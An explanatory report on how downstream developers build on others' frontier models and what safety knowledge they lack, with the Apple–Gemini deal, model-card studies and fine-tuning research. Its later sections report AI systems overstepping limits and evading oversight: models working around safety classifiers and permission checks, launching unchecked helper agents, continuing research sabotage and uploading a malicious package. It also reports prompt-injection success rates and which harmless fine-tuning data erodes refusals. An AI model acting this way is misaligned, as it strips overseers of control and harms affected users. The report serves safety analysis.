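# Safety knowledge gaps when building on licensed or copied frontier AI models

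## How companies build on models they did not design

Many companies build their AI products on models designed by another organisation. The organisation that designed and trained the original model is the upstream developer, and one that builds on, modifies or copies that model is a downstream developer. A downstream developer usually knows its own product and customers well, but it may know much less about the model's failure modes, meaning the specific ways the model goes wrong and the conditions that cause them. The upstream developer learned about these while making and testing the model, and may have shared only some of what it learned. The size of this gap depends primarily on how the downstream developer builds. It might call a model over a network, retrain a downloaded copy, or train its own model on the answers of someone else's, and each method leaves it holding different things.

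### Apple and Gemini

In a prominent case, Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on January 12, 2026, in a two-paragraph statement. According to the text published by Google (2026), the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power the Apple Intelligence features on iPhones and Macs, will be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Gemini is Google's family of frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. The statement gives no terms, and the technology blog Daring Fireball (2026) quotes CNBC's report that Apple declined to comment on them. The statement also does not use the word "licence". That word comes from outsiders, such as the former Apple employee who speaks of licensing in Observer's *Apple Software Chief Craig Federighi Opens Siri AI to App Developers* (2026). Apple clearly has Google's permission to build on Gemini, but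 the companies have not made the limits of that permission public.

"Based on" could mean that Apple altered a copy of Gemini or that it trained its own models on Gemini's answers. These two methods have quite different implications for safety.

Apple published more in June, in a technical overview of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google". AFM 3 Core and the larger AFM 3 Core Advanced run on the device. AFM 3 Cloud, AFM 3 Cloud Pro and an image model run on servers. The overview doesn't mention Gemini, but Apple's press release does, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *Apple's WWDC Announcement of the New Apple Intelligence System* (2026).

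Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, made the most specific statement at a talk for the press. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, he said that Apple had trained four of the five models on proprietary data with reinforcement learning and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models". MacRumors calls this distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The term fits, although Subramanya did not use it in the remarks that MacRumors quotes. "Proprietary data" is a less accurate description, since Apple's overview lists public information, data licensed or bought from third parties, open-source data, data from dedicated studies, and synthetic data. Gemini's outputs may count as synthetic data, but Apple does not say whether they do.

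The fifth and most capable model, Cloud Pro, runs on Nvidia chips in Google's data centres. Subramanya said only that its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models. Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, writes that the new Siri runs on a custom model of 1.2 trillion parameters built on Gemini technology, while *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes the whole family as distilled from unspecified Gemini models. Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models that Google deploys to its customers (also reported in Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*, 2026). Taken literally, his remark doesn't rule out a version of Gemini that Google made for Apple alone. Cloud Pro's provenance, meaning the models, data and training steps it came from, therefore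 remains unclear outside the two companies.

Several other claims about the deal come only from press reports. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* summarises a story in The Information, which reported that Google gave Apple "complete access" to Gemini inside Google's own data centres. According to that story, Apple can train smaller models on Gemini's answers and reasoning. It can also edit Gemini itself, though it had difficulty because Google had tuned the model for chatbots and coding. If the report is right, Apple has much more to work with than an ordinary customer. Mint's *Apple signs multi-year deal with Google to finally fix Siri with Gemini* repeats Bloomberg's reported price of about $1 billion a year. The often-cited $5 billion is one analyst's estimate, according to Observer.

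*Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026) provides a little outside evidence about how Apple built Core Advanced. Simon observed the model running on a Mac but did not open any model files, because Apple's licence forbids reverse engineering. He found that its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces before the model reads it, has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. This does not settle how Apple built the model. Apple would need Google's tokenizer if it started from Google's parameters, but if it distilled from Gemini, it might also find it convenient for both models to split text in the same way.

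Apple had designed language models before the deal, so it presumably understood more of what it received than a company with no such history would. Its technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a model of about 3 billion parameters for the device and a larger one for servers, and the 2026 overview credits Apple's own researchers with the architecture of Core Advanced. However, the overview contains little about how the new models fail. It reports that human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7 percent of prompts and its predecessor on 8.7 percent. On safety, it lists Apple's precautions and claims "significant progress" without giving a figure. It does not mention whether Google told Apple anything about Gemini's failure modes. Apple's chief executive said in November that Siri as a whole handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, but he did not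 say how many of them use the new models.

### Parameters, training and safeguards

A language model is a very large calculation whose behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers set during training. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters. Core Advanced has 20 billion and uses between 1 and 4 billion at a time. Reading these numbers does not tell an engineer what the model will do in the way that reading a program might. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, usually without the training data or code.

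In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model is given an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly predicts the next piece of it. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Most of the model's knowledge and skill comes from this stage. The resulting model can continue a text but has no consistent way of responding to users.

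Apple and others call the later stages of training post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Safety training is the part of post-training meant to make the model itself refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. Its effects are stored in the same parameters as everything else the model has learned, so anyone who later changes those parameters can also change the refusals, on purpose or by accident.

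Fine-tuning, broadly, is any further training of an existing model on new examples. Developers often train only a small add-on, called an adapter, and leave the model's original parameters unchanged. Simon measured 28.7 MiB of changeable weights in the adapter that Core Advanced loads, compared with the 4.95 GB file that holds the main model's 20 billion parameters.

External safeguards are protections outside the model's parameters, such as classifiers that check inputs and outputs, account checks, and monitoring of use. On the same Mac, Simon found a separate process next to Core Advanced that holds two much smaller models of 300 million parameters each. One is a safety classifier and the other is a guard for images, and judging by their names, they screen the user's request. The system log also lists a set of forbidden output tokens and other checks on the answer. The small models have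 their own tokenizer, and Apple can update them without touching the main model. Because these protections are separate from the main model, a copy of its parameters would not include them, and copying its answers would not reproduce the classifiers either.

### The routes

The simplest way to build on someone else's model is wrapping: the company leaves the model unmodified and surrounds it with its own instructions, tools and filters. The model is commonly hosted, meaning that it runs on its provider's computers and the builder exchanges text with it over a network. For example, Siri hands queries that are too complicated for it to ChatGPT, under an agreement between Apple and OpenAI. Maruccia reports in *Apple couldn't build the best AI for Siri, so it's borrowing Google's* that the Google deal did not change Apple's plans for that agreement. Apple also supplies models to other builders.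 Its *Foundation Models framework* gives app makers an interface for putting any large language model, including Apple's own, into an app. An app maker who chooses Apple's on-device model is two steps removed from Gemini and has no contract with Google about it.

A provider may also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. The customer uploads examples, the provider runs the training on its own machines, and the customer then uses the altered model over the network without holding its parameters. When OpenAI opened this service for GPT-4o in August 2024, it presented the start-up Cosine as an early user that had fine-tuned the model into a software-engineering assistant called Genie. The Information describes Apple editing Gemini inside Google's data centres, which would be a privileged version of the same access. Providers can also withdraw this kind of access. Until this year's operating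 systems, Apple let app makers attach their own adapters to its on-device model. It has now removed that option while keeping adapters for itself, and Simon guesses that outside adapters would have broken with every update of the base model.

A company that builds on an open-weight model does not have to go through a provider. It downloads the parameters, trains them further on its own or rented computers, and is accountable for the result only under the terms of the model's public licence. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on topics censored in China. Perplexity's aim was to undo a behaviour that the upstream developer had trained in, and builders are equally free to undo behaviours trained in for safety.

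In distillation, the builder writes a large number of prompts, collects the teacher's answers (and its reasoning, where the teacher reveals it), and trains a student on them. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design, which is much of the appeal for a company that needs a model small enough to run on a phone. Apple's four models are the clearest recent example of distillation with the consent of the teacher's owner. According to The Indian Express' *Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, three unnamed people said that Apple had also trained a model for China in partnership with Alibaba, whose Qwen model is also to go into the Chinese version of Apple Intelligence. This second project is harder to classify because "support" could mean distillation, fine-tuning, or only engineering help.

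Distillation without permission follows the same steps through ordinary customer accounts, usually against the provider's terms of use. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories had done this to its Claude models.

The last route is to take the parameters themselves. The familiar examples are leaks. In January 2024 a model called "miqu" appeared online, and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked it. He added that Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so hobbyists who built on the leaked file were building on a copy of a modified Llama 2. There is no widely known, confirmed case of a company going further by breaking in to obtain frontier weights and selling a product based on them. This is weak evidence that none exists, because such a company would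 have strong reasons to hide where its model came from.

The table shows what a builder normally receives on each route. Individual contracts can give more, and several entries for Apple are unknown.

| Route | Parameters | Training data | Safety training | External safeguards | Designer's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapping a hosted model | No | No | Yes, unaltered | Yes, the provider runs them | Documentation and a customer contract |
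| Fine-tuning through a provider's service | No | No | Yes at first; the new training may weaken it | Largely, since the provider still hosts the model | Documentation and a customer contract |
| Fine-tuning open weights | Yes | Usually not | Yes at first; the builder can weaken or remove it | No, unless the designer publishes filters and the builder installs them | Public documentation, usually with no duty to help |
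| Licensed distillation | Not necessarily; the contract decides | No, only the teacher's outputs | Only so far as it shows in the outputs | No, the builder must make its own | The contract decides; Apple's terms are secret |
| Unlicensed distillation | No | No, only the teacher's outputs | Only so far as it shows in the outputs | No | None |
| Use of stolen weights | Yes | Only if the thief took it too | Yes, until the builder alters it | No | None |

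Licensed and unlicensed distillation differ mainly in the last column, the designer's support, as do open and stolen weights. If that support carries little knowledge about failures in practice, permission may do a lot for a company's legal position but not much for the safety of its product. The original training data is missing on almost every route, so its absence may hurt all these builders but can hardly explain why one route would be safer than another. A company that wraps a hosted model holds none of its parameters yet keeps the most protection, while a company with a full copy has lost the filters that surrounded the original. It remains to be determined which of the missing items matter for safety, and which of them a capable builder can replace with its own work, as Apple has tried to do with its guard models.

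## What the original developer knows and what is passed on

An upstream developer learns how its model fails mainly by building it. Its engineers choose and filter the data, repair training runs that go wrong, test versions that are never released, and hear from colleagues who try the model early. They put some of what they learn into the model card, a document published with the model that describes its uses, tests and limits. For frontier models, developers write a longer version called a system card. The rest stays in internal records or is known only to the people who did the work.

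Anthropic's 2026 system cards are about 200 pages each and contain examples of most of this knowledge. Anthropic published these examples, so they reached downstream developers and give only a hint of what the company kept to itself.

### What a developer learns by making a model

The training data is the most obvious thing that the upstream developer has seen and its customers have not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, describes the data in one paragraph. Anthropic used a "proprietary mix" of public web text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and cleaned it with methods "including deduplication and classification". The paragraph does not identify the other models or the material that the classifiers removed. If a company building a tool for poison-control centres knew that Anthropic had filtered out much of the literature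 on toxins, for instance, it could supply that literature itself and test the model hard on it. The most practical detail provided is the knowledge cutoff of May 2026, which lets a builder decide when its product should look up newer information.

The same company's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists the model's dependencies as "Not applicable". This does not necessarily contradict the card, since the field may only cover whether Opus 5 is a modified version of an earlier model. But a builder who checked only that field would not learn that other models' outputs were used in training.

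Developers have little reason to publish details of the training runs they abandoned. Faults in runs that went ahead are better documented, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* collects several from Anthropic's own disclosures. CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. If the scoring procedure in reinforcement learning has access to this reasoning, the model may learn to write whatever scores well, even if it no longer shows how the model reached its answer. A technical error exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought to scoring in the training of Claude Mythos, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.6 system card that an earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in that model's training. Downstream developers who monitor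 their products by reading the model's reasoning could, if they knew about these errors, rely less on the reasoning and more on logs of what the model did.

Intermediate versions of a model are useful for comparison. Anthropic saves snapshots during training and makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so it can measure what the model can do separately from what it agrees to do. In one test, the helpful-only Opus 5 had to run a simulated social media campaign to discourage people from voting. It scored a median of 23.5 points out of 32, while the finished model refused. A company that plans to fine-tune a model could use such a result to estimate how much harm would become possible if its own training removed the refusals.

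Comparing snapshots also shows which faults later training reduced. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave Claude Mythos Preview tasks in which small steps to compromise research had already been taken. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, an earlier snapshot continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. A builder who knows about the drop from 12 to 7 percent has reason to suspect that training suppressed this behaviour without removing it, and can check whether further fine-tuning brings it back.

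A developer that finds a fault late may patch it outside the model's parameters. In its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported in June that the model had got worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that it could do better in some areas of child safety. The company "largely dealt with" both problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that the model receives in Anthropic's own app, and was still working on a fix in training. A company that calls the model over the network does not automatically get those instructions, so it gets the problems without the patch unless it has read the card and written its own instructions. That passage may be the most valuable one in the card for anyone making a companion app.

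Much of what a developer learns from testing is too bulky to publish. The alignment assessment of Opus 5, which looked for unwanted behaviour such as deception, produced tens of thousands of test transcripts. Anthropic also used automated summaries to inspect more than a million transcripts from training, and found a surprising number of cases where the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A legal research company that knew this would check citations even when the model sounded certain.

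Builders would also benefit from having the tests themselves, many of which are private. Anthropic has 129 internal environments for testing prompt injection in web browsing, an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a page and the model obeys it as if it came from the user. When the models ran with extended reasoning and no additional safeguards, 29.7 percent of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, 3.7 percent against Opus 5 and 0.93 percent against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attacks succeeded against any of the three. Anthropic never runs its own browsing product without safeguards, but another company that builds a browsing agent on one of these models might. The ranking depends on the product. In a test where the models operated a computer's graphical interface, attacks succeeded more often against Sonnet 5 (2.25 percent) than against Mythos 5 (0.82 percent).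 A builder therefore needs a result for its own kind of product, but it cannot run Anthropic's private environments to get one.

Anthropic's staff find failures in everyday use that are too rare for most tests to catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it launched helper agents with their permission checks switched off. These behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions. At a rate of one in 10,000, a builder would need about 30,000 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. A builder who has read the card can skip that search and enforce permissions in its own software, outside the model's reach.

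### How much reaches the builder

Most open-weight models come with much thinner documents. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, as of January 11, 2026, in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Of these models, 99.6 percent had a model card. Safety-specific fields appeared in 75.2 percent, and 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, which tells users what they may not do with the model.

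For the last figure, the researchers did not count Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, because neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen makes up 19.2 percent of the sample, so counting that policy would nearly double the share of models with a policy, to about 40 percent. The lower figure is still the better guide to what a builder finds when it downloads a model and reads what comes with it.

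Chae and colleagues found no evidence that heavy use leads to better documentation, even though popular models have more builders asking questions. Downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a model's card contained. The developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of these keywords, while Qwen's contained few.

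However, counting keywords is a poor way to measure what a reader learns. A card with the warning that the model "may generate harmful content" counts as a hit but gives a builder nothing to test. The researchers complain that such warnings leave out the failures that the developer observed and the conditions under which safety gets worse. They found a word from the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in the documentation of 256 of the 500 models. It seems unlikely that half of the most popular open-weight models carry a considered warning about such weapons, and some of these words probably come from ordinary technical text. The figure of 75.2 percent therefore probably overstates how many cards contain useful safety information.

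Chae and colleagues also describe a "hidden heritage" problem. Many open-weight models were trained partly on the output of other models, through synthetic data, distillation or AI-generated feedback, and developers rarely disclose this in a standard way. A builder therefore cannot tell whether a model's refusal behaviour comes from its named developer or from another company's model. The paper's table of percentages has no row for provenance, so "rarely" is the researchers' judgement rather than a count. That judgement fits the examples from the largest companies. In the description above, Anthropic does not name the models that produced its synthetic data, and Apple's technical overview did not mention Gemini.

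Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, so a low score is at least partly a choice. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers wrote reports for six more.

The title of the results announcement, *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), calls for some caution because part of any fall from earlier years could come from changes to the Index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several existing ones harder to satisfy, and scored some companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. The Index also covers much more than safety, so a builder cannot infer from IBM's score of 95 that IBM's models are safer or that their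 failure modes are better known.

Both studies measure public disclosure. A large customer may learn more under contract, as Apple may have from Google, and European law requires some upstream developers to give builders documentation that the developers do not have to publish. The figures describe a small company's position better than a large partner's.

### What builders do without it

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 builders for *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* and analysed 16 of the interviews, dropping two that had yielded nothing useful. They then surveyed 86 practitioners and sorted 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms, by the concerns raised in the interviews.

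In the survey, poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied as the most widely felt obstacles to handling safety, each with an average agreement of 4.26 out of 5. Their lead was narrow, since ten of the eleven obstacles scored at least 4. One interviewee said that the published benchmarks often have little to do with the project's task and domain, a form of the documentation problem that the keyword counts would not capture.

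In the interviews, 14 of the 16 builders described testing the model themselves, though for some this meant trying a few random questions. Only five mentioned studying information about the model before they used it, and only three mentioned studying the contents of its datasets. Eight said they relied on the company behind the model to follow good safety practice, often because of its reputation. These eight seem to have trusted the supplier instead of seeking information from it, so better model cards would help them only if they started reading them.

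The incident data does not show whether the missing knowledge causes harm. About half of the incidents (440) involved unreliable models, and only four were traced to the contents of the pretraining data, even though 96 percent of survey respondents called checking that data very or extremely important. The respondents may be worrying about the wrong thing, but Gao and colleagues favour the explanation that news reports describe what a product did and seldom trace it to the data behind it. They did not link any incident to the developers they interviewed, so the study does not show which failures a better document would have prevented.

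The study has other limits. It relied on people's own accounts of their work. Fewer than one in ten of the survey respondents worked on safety-critical systems, and nearly half had only one or two years of experience with deep learning. A hospital supplier or a company like Apple might behave differently, but the results probably give a fair picture of ordinary builders. These developers receive thin documentation and pass thin documentation on to anyone who builds on their work, since writing it was among the things they did least often.

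### Chains of suppliers

Many products, including apps that use Apple's on-device model, have more than one supplier. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents such arrangements as a directed graph. Each node is a component, such as a model or a dataset, and an arrow leads from one component to another made from it. A component's developer usually knows what it used directly and perhaps what went into that. If the developer can see m steps back, any connection between components further back than m is what the researchers call a hidden interaction.

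A company might fine-tune a base model on a dataset it has bought. If the seller drew on a source that was also used in the base model's pretraining data, the finished model has in effect been trained on that source twice and may be overconfident about it. The company would not know to check for this because its two suppliers appear independent.

Hopkins and colleagues add two case studies. The first concerns a company whose hiring tool runs on a chain of other companies' models and which must explain its decisions to applicants. The company cannot examine its suppliers' models as it could its own. Each supplier instead passes on an estimate of how much a small change in each input would change its model's output, and the company multiplies these estimates together by the chain rule of calculus. Every estimate contains some error. For a straight chain of d models, the researchers prove that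 the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most

C₃^(d−1) · e + C₄ · (1 + C₃ + … + C₃^(d−2))

where e is the error in the explanation that enters at the top of the chain, and C₃ and C₄ are constants that depend, among other things, on how noisy the estimates are. If C₃ were 2, a chain of four models would multiply the original error by eight, and the second term would then add the errors from the later steps. The limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain whenever C₃ is greater than 1.

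The researchers also simulated branching chains of small neural networks on artificial data. The longer and wider the chain, the less the combined explanation agreed with one computed directly from the whole system. A rejected applicant who followed the combined explanation would have to change more about themselves to reverse the decision than one who followed the direct explanation.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude from this that developers should be careful with any kind of information passed along a chain. This is sensible advice, but the proof covers only one type of numerical explanation, under assumptions such as random and independent errors. It does not cover written documents such as system cards, which are not multiplied together. Written knowledge is probably lost in a simpler way, when each company summarises its supplier's document for its own customers and leaves out what seems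 unimportant.

The second case study is about design choices, and it applies even to a chain with one link. The researchers trained image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. As a stand-in for a fairness requirement, they penalized the models for relying on the background of the picture. They then fine-tuned the classifiers under various fairness requirements, training more than 10,000 models in all. Fine-tuning could undo the original requirement, but the stronger that requirement had been, the worse the trade-off between accuracy and fairness that the fine-tuned model could reach. The type of fairness chosen for the original training also affected the result more than the type chosen for fine-tuning.

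In a simplified linear setting, they can show why:

(εᵥ / εₚ) · C₅ ≤ ‖r‖ ≤ ηᵥ · C₆

Here εₚ and εᵥ measure how much the upstream and downstream models depend on the feature the upstream developer wanted the model to ignore. ηᵥ measures how far the downstream model departs from its builder's own requirement, ‖r‖ is the size of the weights learned in fine-tuning, and C₅ and C₆ are constants. The builder may not be able to both undo the upstream choice and meet its own requirement closely. Undoing the choice makes εᵥ large, which raises the lower limit on ‖r‖, while meeting the requirement closely makes ηᵥ small, which lowers the upper limit.

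These were small image classifiers, and a language model might behave differently. Still, the result is a reason to care about upstream choices even when fine-tuning appears to have erased them. A builder who didn't know about the penalty would see only that its model performed poorly however it adjusted the training, and might spend a long time looking for the fault in its own data.

### What the designer does not know either

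All of this may overstate how much upstream developers know about their models. They did not program their models' behaviour line by line, and their own models surprise them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face.

Anthropic had a similar experience. In one of its 2026 incidents, Mythos 5 worked hard to get a malicious package onto PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software. Anthropic considers these incidents more serious than the forms of the same behaviour it had described in earlier system cards. In July it rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low, but in September it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment for Mythos 5.1 as low, and gave the recent incidents as a reason for its greater uncertainty.

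The objection is right on an important point, because nobody can yet predict how a frontier model will act in every new setting, and no system card, contract or licence can pass on knowledge that does not exist. This also weakens the argument that having a licence makes a product safer. If the worst failures surprise the original developer too, a licensed company may be about as exposed to them as one that copied the model.

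The original developer still knows more than those who build on its model. Anthropic knows what its filters removed from the data, which weaknesses it patched only in the claude.ai instructions, and how earlier snapshots behaved. Its customers know these things only if Anthropic publishes them. The original developer is also better able to investigate unexpected behaviour. After the PyPI incident, Anthropic could read Mythos 5's chain of thought, in which the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, and compare this with the clear evidence available to the model that it was on the real internet. Anthropic could also search the training records for the origin of the behaviour. A builder whose product did something similar would have its own logs, but no snapshots or training transcripts to compare them with.

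The original developer may also lack knowledge that the builder has. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees made speech-recognition software for children in rural areas and worked with local organisations to record their accents. The original developer of the underlying model probably knew much less than this builder about how those children speak, and a longer model card would not have changed that.

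A fact can move from one group to another over time. Until someone at Anthropic noticed the error that exposed the chains of thought, the company knew no more about it than its customers did. Between that discovery and its publication, any customer who monitored Opus 4.6 by reading its reasoning was relying on something Anthropic already had reason to doubt.

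## How fine-tuning changes a model's safety

Safety training is stored in a model's parameters, so fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. Researchers have repeatedly found that safety can get worse even when every fine-tuning example is harmless. The loss ranges from almost nothing to near-total collapse, depending on the model, the data and the length of training. In tests, much of this loss can be prevented if the developer has certain resources from the start.

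### Why harmless data can weaken safety

Fine-tuning lowers a number called the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the answers in the training examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe it as a search for the change in parameters, Δθ, that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ stands for the original parameters, and aᵢ is the desired answer to the user's message uᵢ under the standing instructions sᵢ. The sum covers only the new examples. If they are all database queries, it contains no term for refusing to help with fraud, so training can erode that behaviour without any sign of it in the loss.

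Suppose the upstream developer has a set of harmful requests with suitable replies, and let Lₛ be the loss on that set. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, showing how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. A training step on the new task moves the parameters against the task gradient gₜ by a small step size η, so Δθ = −η gₜ. For a step this small, the safety loss changes by roughly its own gradient gₛ times the movement:

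ΔLₛ ≈ gₛ · Δθ = −η (gₛ · gₜ)

The dot is an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. If it is positive, one step improves both task performance and safety, but if it is negative, the two gradients conflict and the step that improves task performance makes safety worse.

A model with only two parameters might have a task gradient of (3, 4) and a safety gradient of (−2, 1). The inner product is 3 × (−2) + 4 × 1 = −2, so with a step size of 0.01, one training step raises the safety loss by 0.02. The same step lowers the task loss by 0.01 × (3² + 4²) = 0.25. With different training data, the task gradient might be (1, 4). The inner product would then be +2, and the step would lower the safety loss by 0.02 and the task loss by 0.17. The developer sees the task loss fall in both cases, so it cannot tell from that loss whether safety is improving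 or getting worse.

To find out, the developer would need gₛ, which requires the safety data. Without the original data, it can write some harmful requests and refusals of its own and calculate a substitute gradient from them. This works better than one might expect, but the substitute only covers behaviour the developer thought to include.

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured the two gradients in real models. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on maths and on database code, the gradients conflicted at most steps, though some examples helped safety. The safety gradient was also narrow. Ten directions accounted for 85 percent of its strength in this model, compared with 45 percent for the maths gradient and 35 percent for the code gradient. Training on an ordinary task pushes the parameters in many directions, and some of these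 are likely to oppose the few that matter for refusal.

### From the first findings to longer training

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safety. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, both now long out of date. The harmless data included Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and a set of questions about images. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Both models gave more harmful answers than before, though the effect was smaller than after training on deliberately harmful examples. The researchers suggested that the models might have forgotten some of their safety training, or that training purely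 for helpfulness works against caution.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where the only setting customers could change was the number of passes through the data. Fine-tuning can therefore weaken a model's safety training even when the customer has no access to its parameters. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), by members of the same team, argues that a hosted model which customers can fine-tune is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the policy debate assumed. That seems right for the safety training, though a hosted model can still keep its provider's external safeguards.

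Zhang and colleagues followed three newer models through longer training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a larger set of questions paired with code in the database language SQL. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered from a test set published by Qi and colleagues.

| Model | Training data | Before | 5 passes | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
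| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Maths | 1.5 | 7.6 | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SQL | 1.5 | 28.5 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | Maths | 23.6 | 29.4 | 34.5 | 42.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | SQL | 23.6 | 34.5 | 41.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Maths | 12.1 | 14.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SQL | 12.1 | 27.0 | 39.4 | 52.8 |

Every row of the table gets worse each time training is extended, yet the model does very well on the developer's usual checks. After five passes, Llama's accuracy on maths had risen from 76.7 to 84.9 percent and its SQL score from 26.4 to 98.3, and its general knowledge had improved slightly. Twenty passes is a lot, and Zhang and colleagues use five in their main experiments, so the middle of the table is probably a better guide to ordinary practice.

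The table may also make SQL look more dangerous than it is. The SQL set is roughly ten times the size of the maths set, so a model that had gone through it five times had seen more examples than one that had gone through the maths set twenty times. Some of the difference between the subjects could come from the amount of training.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, also found that fine-tuning on more data reduces safety more. They trained Qwen3-8B on sets of 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples. The final safety score, assigned by an automatic rater, dropped from 3.8 with the smallest set to −0.3 with the largest.

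Safety doesn't always decline steadily during fine-tuning. When the same model was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its parameters moved fastest towards an unsafe state early on, yet its safety score only slipped from about 5 to 4. Later the parameters moved more slowly, but the score fell below 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined more evenly when trained on Alpaca. The first-order formula describes the effect of one small training step, so it is a poor guide to the effect of thousands. A developer who tests safety halfway through training and finds little change could still see a large drop in the second half.

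### Which examples do the damage

Wang and colleagues then tried to identify which of the harmless examples were responsible. They scored each example's risk by whether training on it would move the parameters more towards an unsafe version of the model or a safer one. They then ranked the examples in each dataset by this score, took five groups of 1,000 from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each group.

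The copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the riskiest group of Dolly examples answered 71.27 percent of harmful requests. The rates for the next three groups were 29.45, 10.18 and 7.27 percent, and the rate for the safest was 2.55 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate ranged from 79.82 to 4.73 percent. All these examples came from the same ordinary dataset, and a toxicity filter would not have removed them. The ranking was also useful across models. Scores calculated on Qwen3-8B correctly ordered the groups for Qwen3-32B, which is four times larger, and harmful compliance fell from 28.91 percent for the riskiest group to 2.00 percent for the safest.

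A developer could use such scores to leave out the riskiest examples, but it would need collections of safe and unsafe answers to calculate them. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 safe examples and 3,000 unsafe ones. They acknowledge that someone could misuse the scores to select the riskiest examples.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conflict between gradients is the main cause. Training on harmless examples broke safety to a similar degree whether the examples conflicted strongly with safety, conflicted little, or were picked at random. In the worst case, a model that had refused almost every harmful request answered 85.7 percent of them after training on 100 harmless examples. The researchers did the safety training for at least some of their models themselves, so a commercial model with more thorough safety training might stay safer after fine-tuning.

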